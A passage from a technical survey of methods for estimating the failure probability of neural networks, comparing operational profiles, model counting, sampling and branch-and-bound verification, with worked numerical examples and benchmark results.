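The method rests on six assumptions:

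- The data represent the operational profile.
- Examples of different classes are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
- All inputs in a small cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell.
- The errors in the estimated failure rates and cell probabilities are independent.

This approach therefore still assumes a uniform distribution, but only within each small cell, where the assumption is easier to defend because inputs may differ only by noise. Zhao and colleagues warn that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may not be uniform even within a cell.

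Some of the results look too optimistic. If the data represent the profile, the ordinary test error already estimates the failure rate, yet for the sparse data that error is about ten times the weighted result. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low averages in the main example to a robust network, but the averages could also be low because the method labels cells that contain no data by the majority of the network's own predictions. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore appears perfect. The upper confidence limit for the main example, 0.4899 percent, also seems too low. It follows from the published formula only if the value listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If the value is a variance, the limit should be about 0.9 percent.

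An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean that every cell fails 1 percent of the time, or that 1 percent of the inputs fall in cells that always fail. The cumulative robustness curve of Li and colleagues distinguishes these cases by giving, for each threshold t, the probability that a random input has a local failure rate of at most t.

Dong and colleagues extended the method to larger problems by evaluating a random sample of regions instead of the most probable ones. They tested it on a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment and on a wheeled robot that recognizes five traffic signs. The profile for the underwater robot was again fairly flat. For the wheeled robot, training on deliberately altered images lowered the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy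 can make a network less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust.

### When the profile is uncertain

Later work extends the operational profile to large language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. They group tasks into domains and subdomains, and they report a range of results because assessors may disagree about what to assume before seeing the data. In their experiments, they use the sizes of benchmark datasets in place of a real profile, and they state that this does not solve the problem of finding one.

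*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats the profile itself as uncertain. It divides the inputs to a workflow of several language-model agents into groups and estimates each group's share from a usage log. It fixes only the prior's total weight, measured in imaginary log entries, rather than choosing one prior distribution, so each group's share has a range of possible values. For example, if the log has 100 entries, none from a certain group, and the prior counts as two entries, that group's share could be anywhere from 0 to 2/102, or about 2 percent. If the system always fails on that group, uncertainty about the profile alone can add as much as two percentage points to the failure probability.

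The same idea would work for networks verified by counting. An analyst could count violations within each group of inputs to find that group's failure rate, then report the range of overall failure rates across all plausible shares of inputs from each group. The analyst would still need to justify the weights given to inputs within each group.

### Attackers choose their inputs

An operational profile is suitable for accidental failures, where nobody picks inputs to cause harm. When an attacker picks the inputs, the risk depends on whether the attacker can produce a violating input and how hard it is to find one. The frequency of violating inputs in normal use hardly matters.

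Someone who has planted a trojan does not need to search for violations. If a trigger fixes 40 of the pixels, the images that contain it make up at most one trillionth of the hypercube. The violation fraction is then negligible, even though the attack can succeed every time.

The size of V does limit how far an attacker must move from an ordinary input, at least if inputs are uniform. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove that if a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of all n-bit inputs, then for large n an attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs by flipping at most about 1.17√n bits. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or 1.2 percent of the input.

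The proof uses the fact that, among all sets of a given size in the hypercube, a ball around a single input has the fewest other inputs nearby, so it is the hardest error set for an attacker to reach. If the ball is centered on the input with only 1s, a random input's distance from it depends on how many 1s that input has, a number with a standard deviation of √n/2. A ball containing 1 percent of inputs starts about 2.33 standard deviations above the average number of 1s, so an input with an average number of 1s is about 1.17√n flips away.

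The same calculation for a violation fraction of one in a million gives 4.75 standard deviations, or about 2.4√n flips. For 10,000 bits, the limit rises from 117 to about 238 flips, so making violations 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles the number of flips guaranteed to be enough.

Diochnos and colleagues note that their results do not cover the distributions of real images or voices. Their theorem also shows only that nearby errors exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds them when the parts of an input are independent. The attacker needs only to draw random inputs and check whether a given input is an error. The running time grows polynomially with the input's length and with 1/P(V), so the algorithm is practical if errors are fairly common but not if their probability is, say, 2⁻⁸⁰.

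Etesami and colleagues also prove that simpler searches can take exponentially long, including any that choose all their test inputs in advance. A tester who tries random changes and finds no failure therefore has little evidence about what a better search would find. An attacker who has the network's weights can give the formula to a solver, as a verifier does, and may find a violating input even if there is only one. Against such an attacker, only a count of zero over all the inputs the attacker can produce offers a guarantee.

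### When the inputs change

A network's violating set stays the same after deployment unless someone changes the network or the property, but the inputs the network receives may change much sooner. If a sensor deteriorates and its flip rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the failure probability in the earlier example of a noisy digit rises from about 0.5 percent to 5.3 percent. The violation fraction does not reflect this increase because it does not depend on the flip rate.

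Analysts can prepare for some shifts by dividing the inputs into groups and finding the failure rate in each. They can then calculate the overall rate for any new mix of groups without another count, and that rate can't exceed the rate in the worst group. Both the calculation and the limit hold only if the distribution within each group stays the same, which is less plausible for large groups than for small ones.

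Zhao argues that a reliability claim should list the conditions under which it expires, and distinguishes changes to the system, to its use, and to how people judge failures. For a counted network, changing the weights or the definition of failure changes V and requires a new count. A new profile leaves V unchanged, so an analyst with a compiled circuit only has to evaluate the circuit again.

### Number of uses and severity

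A small failure probability can still produce many failures if the network is used often. If uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, this is about 0.1 percent for a thousand uses and 63 percent for a million. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day, so a network with this failure probability that processes all of them would fail about 2.6 times a day on average.

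But successive pictures are not independent. If failures come in runs of 100 because a difficult scene lasts a few seconds, the average is still 2.6 failed pictures a day, but a run occurs only about once every 39 days. Whether runs are better than isolated failures depends on the application, because a robot may be able to ignore one failed picture but not three seconds of them.

Failures also differ in the harm they do. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic light classifier, where mistaking red for green is dangerous and the reverse mainly causes delay. A count that combines both errors weights them equally. An analyst can instead write a separate formula for each type of failure, compute the probability that it holds, and multiply that by an estimate of the harm. If one type has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and does 1 unit of harm, and another has a probability of 1 in a million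 and does 10,000 units, the rarer type accounts for ten times as much expected harm.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each type, but a log might record only that four failures occurred. They show that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to allow for the missing detail. They also describe ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, none of which a violation fraction measures.

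Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. It can also be safe but unreliable if it fails often but harmlessly. Whether a misclassification causes harm depends on the rest of the system. Dong and colleagues trace how a misclassification by the underwater robot could lead to a collision. They use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures cause a larger one. Suppose a collision requires both a misclassification, with probability 0.001, and an independent failure of a backup guidance system, with probability 0.01. The probability of a collision is then 0.00001. If the two failures are not independent, for example because murky water affects both systems, it could be as high as 0.001.

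### Can a uniform fraction still rank networks?

A defender of uniform counting might agree that violation fractions are not failure rates but argue that they are still useful for comparing networks. If network A violates a property on one in a million inputs and network B on one in a thousand, A may seem safer.

A is guaranteed to be safer than B if P is close enough to uniform. Suppose every input's probability under P is between 1/c and c times its probability under the uniform distribution. Then A fails with probability at most c/1,000,000, and B with probability at least 1/(1,000 × c). A's failure probability is therefore lower whenever c² is below 1,000, or c is below about 32. In the model with independent pixels, the blank image is about 10²⁴ times as likely as under the uniform distribution, so c must be at least that large. If some allowed inputs never occur in practice, no value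 of c satisfies the condition.

The network with the larger violation fraction can therefore fail less often in deployment. Suppose network A fails on all 100-pixel images with at most 26 dark pixels, and network B fails on all those with at least 66. B's violation fraction is about a thousand times A's, but A fails on nearly every digit and B on almost none.

This example is contrived, and a ranking could be right most of the time without a guarantee, but the evidence that it is right that often is weak. The two networks that Shi and colleagues compared kept their order on test images, but in the trojan experiments the two rankings were almost unrelated.

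Rankings can also depend on the profile when all the tasks are realistic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested language models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9 percent of the first set and 55.2 percent of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 90.0 and 84.0 percent. With these scores, GPT-4o has the higher overall accuracy only if the second set makes up less than about 3 percent of the tasks.

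If every input that violates the property in network A also violates it in network B, then A cannot fail more often than B under any input distribution P. The original toy network and its trojaned version are an example, because the alteration only added a violating input. An analyst can check this condition by building a formula for "A fails and B does not", with both networks taking the same input bits. If the formula has no solutions, the ranking holds for every distribution on the inputs covered. If it has solutions, A's failure probability can exceed B's by at most the probability of those inputs, and the analyst can examine whether they resemble inputs the network will receive in use.

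## When does counting beat sampling or branch and bound?

If an analyst can draw random inputs from P, the simplest way to estimate the probability of a violation is to run the network on those inputs and record how often it fails. Sampling needs no formula, works for any kind of network and handles any dependence between bits. The alternatives are counting and branch and bound, which splits the input space into parts and bounds the network's output on each. Both usually take more work, so they are worth using only when they provide something that sampling does not.

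### How many runs sampling needs

If a network fails with probability p, the chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops to 5 percent when N is about 3/p. So about 3 million runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million.

Estimating p within a fixed factor takes more runs, because some of them have to fail. With 10/p runs, the sample contains ten failures on average, and the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 about 93 percent of the time, which is better than the 80 percent that NPAQ guarantees by default. A standard error of 10 percent of p takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs.

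| Failure probability | Failure-free runs to rule out a higher rate | Runs for a factor of 1.8 | Runs for a 10 percent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

These numbers do not depend on the length of the input. If an absolute error is good enough, they do not depend on p either. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs give an estimate within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence.

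The analyst does not know p in advance, and stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes errors more likely than the usual formulas give. VeriFair, the fairness tool by Bastani and colleagues, avoids this problem by using statistical bounds that hold at every possible stopping point. It only needs to run the program under test. It reached a verdict in 697 seconds on a network that classifies hand-drawn sketches, with the same error limit as in the income tests, 10⁻¹⁰. That network has about 16 million parameters, roughly 300 times as many as NPAQ's largest.

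Sampling could have reproduced most of NPAQ's results quickly. The lowest of the 55 completed trojan counts is 0.15 percent, so about 6,700 random images with the trigger would have been enough to match the default guarantee for any one of them.

The largest robustness queries in Baluta and colleagues' paper cover only about 75 million images, which is few enough to check one at a time, though they describe the space as too large for that. Running even the largest network on all of these images takes about 4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes at most. Checking every image would give an exact result and would also settle the 17 five-flip queries on that network that timed out after 24 hours.

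### What the hardness result rules out

Baluta and colleagues also remark that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomized method, including Monte Carlo sampling, can guarantee an estimate within any chosen factor for every network. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP contains those that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with errors in only one direction. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

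Any Boolean formula in clause form can be translated into a binarized network and a property with the same number of solutions. An estimate within a fixed factor of the true count must be 0 if there are no solutions and above 0 otherwise. A fast estimator with this guarantee could therefore quickly determine whether a given formula has a solution, a problem that is the standard example of a hard problem in NP.

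The hard cases are formulas with very few solutions. If a formula over 100 bits has exactly one solution, random sampling needs about 10³⁰ runs on average to find it. But if an analyst only cares about failure probabilities of at least one in a thousand, 10,000 runs are enough for any network, and the difficulty of finding rare solutions doesn't affect the choice of method.

The remark also applies to counters. ApproxMC is no exception, because it relies on a satisfiability solver, which can take exponential time. The solver's speed on the formulas of real networks has to be measured by experiment. In experiments by Baluta and colleagues, the share of inputs that satisfied the formula had little effect on the running time. This is a better argument for counting than the theorem, since sampling takes longer as failures become rarer.

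To estimate roughly when counting becomes faster than sampling, suppose a computer can run a small binarized network a million times a second. In 20 minutes, about as long as NPAQ's fairness counts took at the default settings, it completes 1.2 billion runs, enough to match the default guarantee if p is above about one in 120 million. In 24 hours, NPAQ's time limit, it completes enough runs to match the guarantee if p is above about one in 9 billion.

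Specialized samplers can estimate lower failure probabilities by steering towards failures and correcting for the bias. Baluta and colleagues point out that these samplers do not provide the same guarantee. One risk is that the estimate omits a separate cluster of failures that the search never reached.

### Rare failures and the tail of the model

Counting therefore becomes useful at probabilities of around one in 100 million or less, which are far too low to check against data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an event that occurs in none of them could still have a probability of up to about 1 in 20,000, at 95 percent confidence. Checking a rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million real images, and an analyst who had them could run the network on them without a model of P.

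For example, suppose a network fails on 10×10 images with 40 or more dark pixels. An analyst fits a model in which each pixel is independently dark with probability 0.13, and a counter correctly computes the failure probability under this model as about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. In reality, one image in 100,000 is drawn with a thick pen, which darkens each pixel with probability 0.4. These images barely change the average frequencies, and the 60,000 training images have a 72 percent chance of including no thick-pen failures. But thick-pen images raise the true failure probability to about 5 in a million, roughly 360,000 times the computed value.

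A serious objection to weighted counting with a fitted model is that it takes less compute than sampling only when the answer depends on the model's tail, the part that describes inputs too rare to appear in the data. When there is enough data to check the model, sampling from it takes little compute.

The objection does not apply when P is not an estimate. In randomized smoothing, for example, software flips the input bits at a rate the designer chose, so the probability of every pattern of flips is known exactly. A specification can also fix the distribution. A contract might require a failure probability below one in a billion when each bit flips independently with probability 0.0001. A count can then determine whether the network meets the contract, but not whether the real hardware behaves that way.

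Failures may be rare only because the inputs that cause them are rare, and an analyst who knows the input distribution can sample those inputs directly. Suppose each of 100 pixels flips with probability 0.001, and a network misclassifies 22 percent of the images with exactly five flips but none with fewer. Exactly five pixels flip about 7 times in 100 million, so sampling from the noise would take about 660 million runs to find ten failures. The analyst can instead draw only images with five flips, estimate the failure share from about 45 runs, and multiply it by the known probability of five flips. Images with six or more flips can add at most about one in a billion to the failure probability.

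Counting has a clear advantage only if failures are also rare within every group that the analyst can sample separately.

### Splitting the input space

Many networks have real-valued inputs and weights, so a Boolean count does not apply directly. Binarizing them first does not solve the problem because it generally changes which inputs violate the property, as *The #DNN-Verification Problem* points out.

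Boetius and colleagues compute the probability of a violation for real-valued networks by dividing the input space into boxes. A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm starts with one box that covers the whole space and repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability under P.
2. Compute limits on the network's output for each selected box, by working out layer by layer which values the neurons can take.
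3. If the limits show that every input in a box violates the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound on P(V). If they show that none does, subtract it from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
4. Split the remaining selected boxes in two along one input.

Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and fails if their sum exceeds 1.5. The table shows the boxes after a few splits, grouped by result, under two distributions. Under the second, the inputs are independent, and each exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.1 and 0.75 with probability 0.02.

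| Inputs | Range of the sum | Result | Uniform probability | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one below 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | Safe | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both from 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | Safe | 0.0625 | 0.0064 |
| One from 0.5 to 0.75, the other above 0.75 | 1.25 to 1.75 | Undecided | 0.125 | 0.0032 |
| Both above 0.75 | 1.5 to 2 | Violating | 0.0625 | 0.0004 |

Under the uniform distribution, the boxes bound P(V) between 0.0625 and 0.1875, and its true value is 0.125. Under the second distribution, the same boxes bound P(V) between 0.0004 and 0.0036. Further splits would narrow both ranges.

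The algorithm accepts any distribution for which it can calculate the probability of a box exactly, including independent variables, mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated normal variables, a linear layer added in front of the network turns independent normal variables into correlated ones. This gives a much wider choice of distributions than literal weights do. The bounds are certain, with no ε or δ, except that the implementation does not account for floating-point rounding errors. An analyst can also stop the algorithm at any time and still have valid bounds.

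In one test, Boetius and colleagues used a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They took 25 starting points and let two of the five inputs vary by up to 5 percent of their range. Bounding the probability of each of the five outputs at each point gave 125 problems, which took 21 seconds each on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, needed 33 minutes per problem on better hardware. The comparison is inexact because the team had to choose its own starting points, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

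### The uniform case

Under a uniform distribution, the probability of a box is its share of the total volume, and the task becomes #DNN-Verification. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that this version is #P-complete and gives an exact algorithm for it. The algorithm uses a standard verifier to check whether each part of the input space contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If a part contains both, the algorithm splits it in two. The algorithm took more than three hours for small networks with two inputs, and it did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five or ten.

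The paper also presents an approximate method, CountingProVe, which repeatedly splits the input space so that each side has about the same number of violations and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining part is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales up the result. On five ACAS Xu networks, it produced intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide at 99 percent confidence, taking about four hours per network. Plain sampling would be much faster, since by Hoeffding's inequality about 12,000 runs of the network give an interval three points wide at the same confidence.

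Boetius and colleagues computed guaranteed bounds for networks from the same family. For one network, they showed that the violation rate was between 0.17 and 2.92 percent after ten seconds, and between 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. An exact tool had taken almost nine hours to find the true value of 1.43 percent. Sampling would need about 5,500 random runs to give an interval as narrow as the one-hour bounds, but only with 95 percent confidence.

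Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable in high-risk applications. Their argument is convincing when the input distribution P is fixed by design. When P is fitted to data, a sampling error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is negligible compared with the likely errors in P, so removing it hardly makes the result more reliable.

### Networks with more inputs

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if at least 51 of its 100 input bits are 1. A box fixes some of the bits and leaves the rest free, so it determines the output only if it fixes at least 51 ones or at least 50 zeros. Such a box has probability at most 2⁻⁵⁰ under the uniform distribution, so covering the whole space takes at least 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. A binary decision diagram for the same function needs only a few thousand nodes,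 because partial inputs of the same length with the same number of ones can share a node.

Li and colleagues' work on probabilistic hulls reduces the number of boxes by choosing better places to split. Their method runs the network on random points, keeps mostly those whose outputs are near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them, which divides the points with a series of yes-or-no questions. The method uses these divisions as the new boxes and checks each one with guaranteed limits on the network's output. The inputs must be normally distributed but may be correlated.

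On nine ACAS Xu networks, the final bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. For a simulated rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were 8 to 65 points apart. A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks, but it always split the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues used a more selective rule in their experiments.

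Neither approach is currently suited to rare failures. If P(V) is one in a billion, the total probability of the undecided boxes has to fall to a similar level before the upper bound is useful. The hull method stops refining regions with a probability below 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu and below 10⁻³ for the rocket controller.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. Its networks use ReLU neurons, which output 0 if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Each split produces two simpler problems, one for each sign of a neuron's sum, and the neuron is linear in both. Once every relevant sign is fixed, the network is linear, and the probability of that case is the probability that a random input satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

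They tested whether adding small Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input leaves the network's answer unchanged with probability at least 0.95. The table shows the share of problems solved within 120 seconds on four benchmarks, and the last column gives the result for the better of their two splitting rules. The input-splitting tool is by Boetius and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
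|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting neurons clearly works better with many inputs, but the resulting regions are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are hard to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the final answer is not certain, though its confidence is above 99.99 percent in nearly all cases.

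That makes plain sampling a direct alternative, but the main comparison covers only analytical methods. If the true probability is at least one percentage point away from 0.95, about 46,000 runs of the network are enough to answer the same question with the same confidence.

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) presents pact, an approximate counter that goes beyond Boolean formulas to those that mix discrete and continuous variables. It solved 456 of 3,119 test formulas, while the best earlier tool solved 83. But pact counts each setting of the discrete variables once if any continuous values make the formula true, however unlikely those values are. Its count therefore does not give the probability that a network with random real-valued inputs fails.

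### Choosing a method

Sampling should usually come first, because it is quick to set up and works for common and moderately rare failures. Branch and bound is the better choice for a real-valued network with few inputs if the analyst needs guaranteed bounds. Counting is the better choice for a small binarized network if failures are extremely rare, P is known exactly and an estimate within a fixed factor is enough. For weighted counting, the network should also have no more than about 100 input bits, the limit DeWeight's developers give.

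| | Approximate counting | Sampling | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Binarized | Any | Real-valued | Real-valued, with ReLU neurons |
| Distributions | Uniform, independent bits, or anything a formula can generate from random bits | Any that the analyst can draw from | Any with a calculable probability for each box | Gaussian in the tests; others by integration or sampling |
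| Guarantee | Within a factor of 1 + ε with probability at least 1 − δ | Statistical, with an error probability as small as the analyst likes | Certain lower and upper bounds | Certain in theory, statistical in the tests |
| Practical limit | About 50,000 parameters without weights, and about 100 input bits with them | Number of runs grows in proportion to 1/P(V) | About ten inputs, or more if the noise is very small | Up to 3,072 inputs in the tests, with less success on larger networks |
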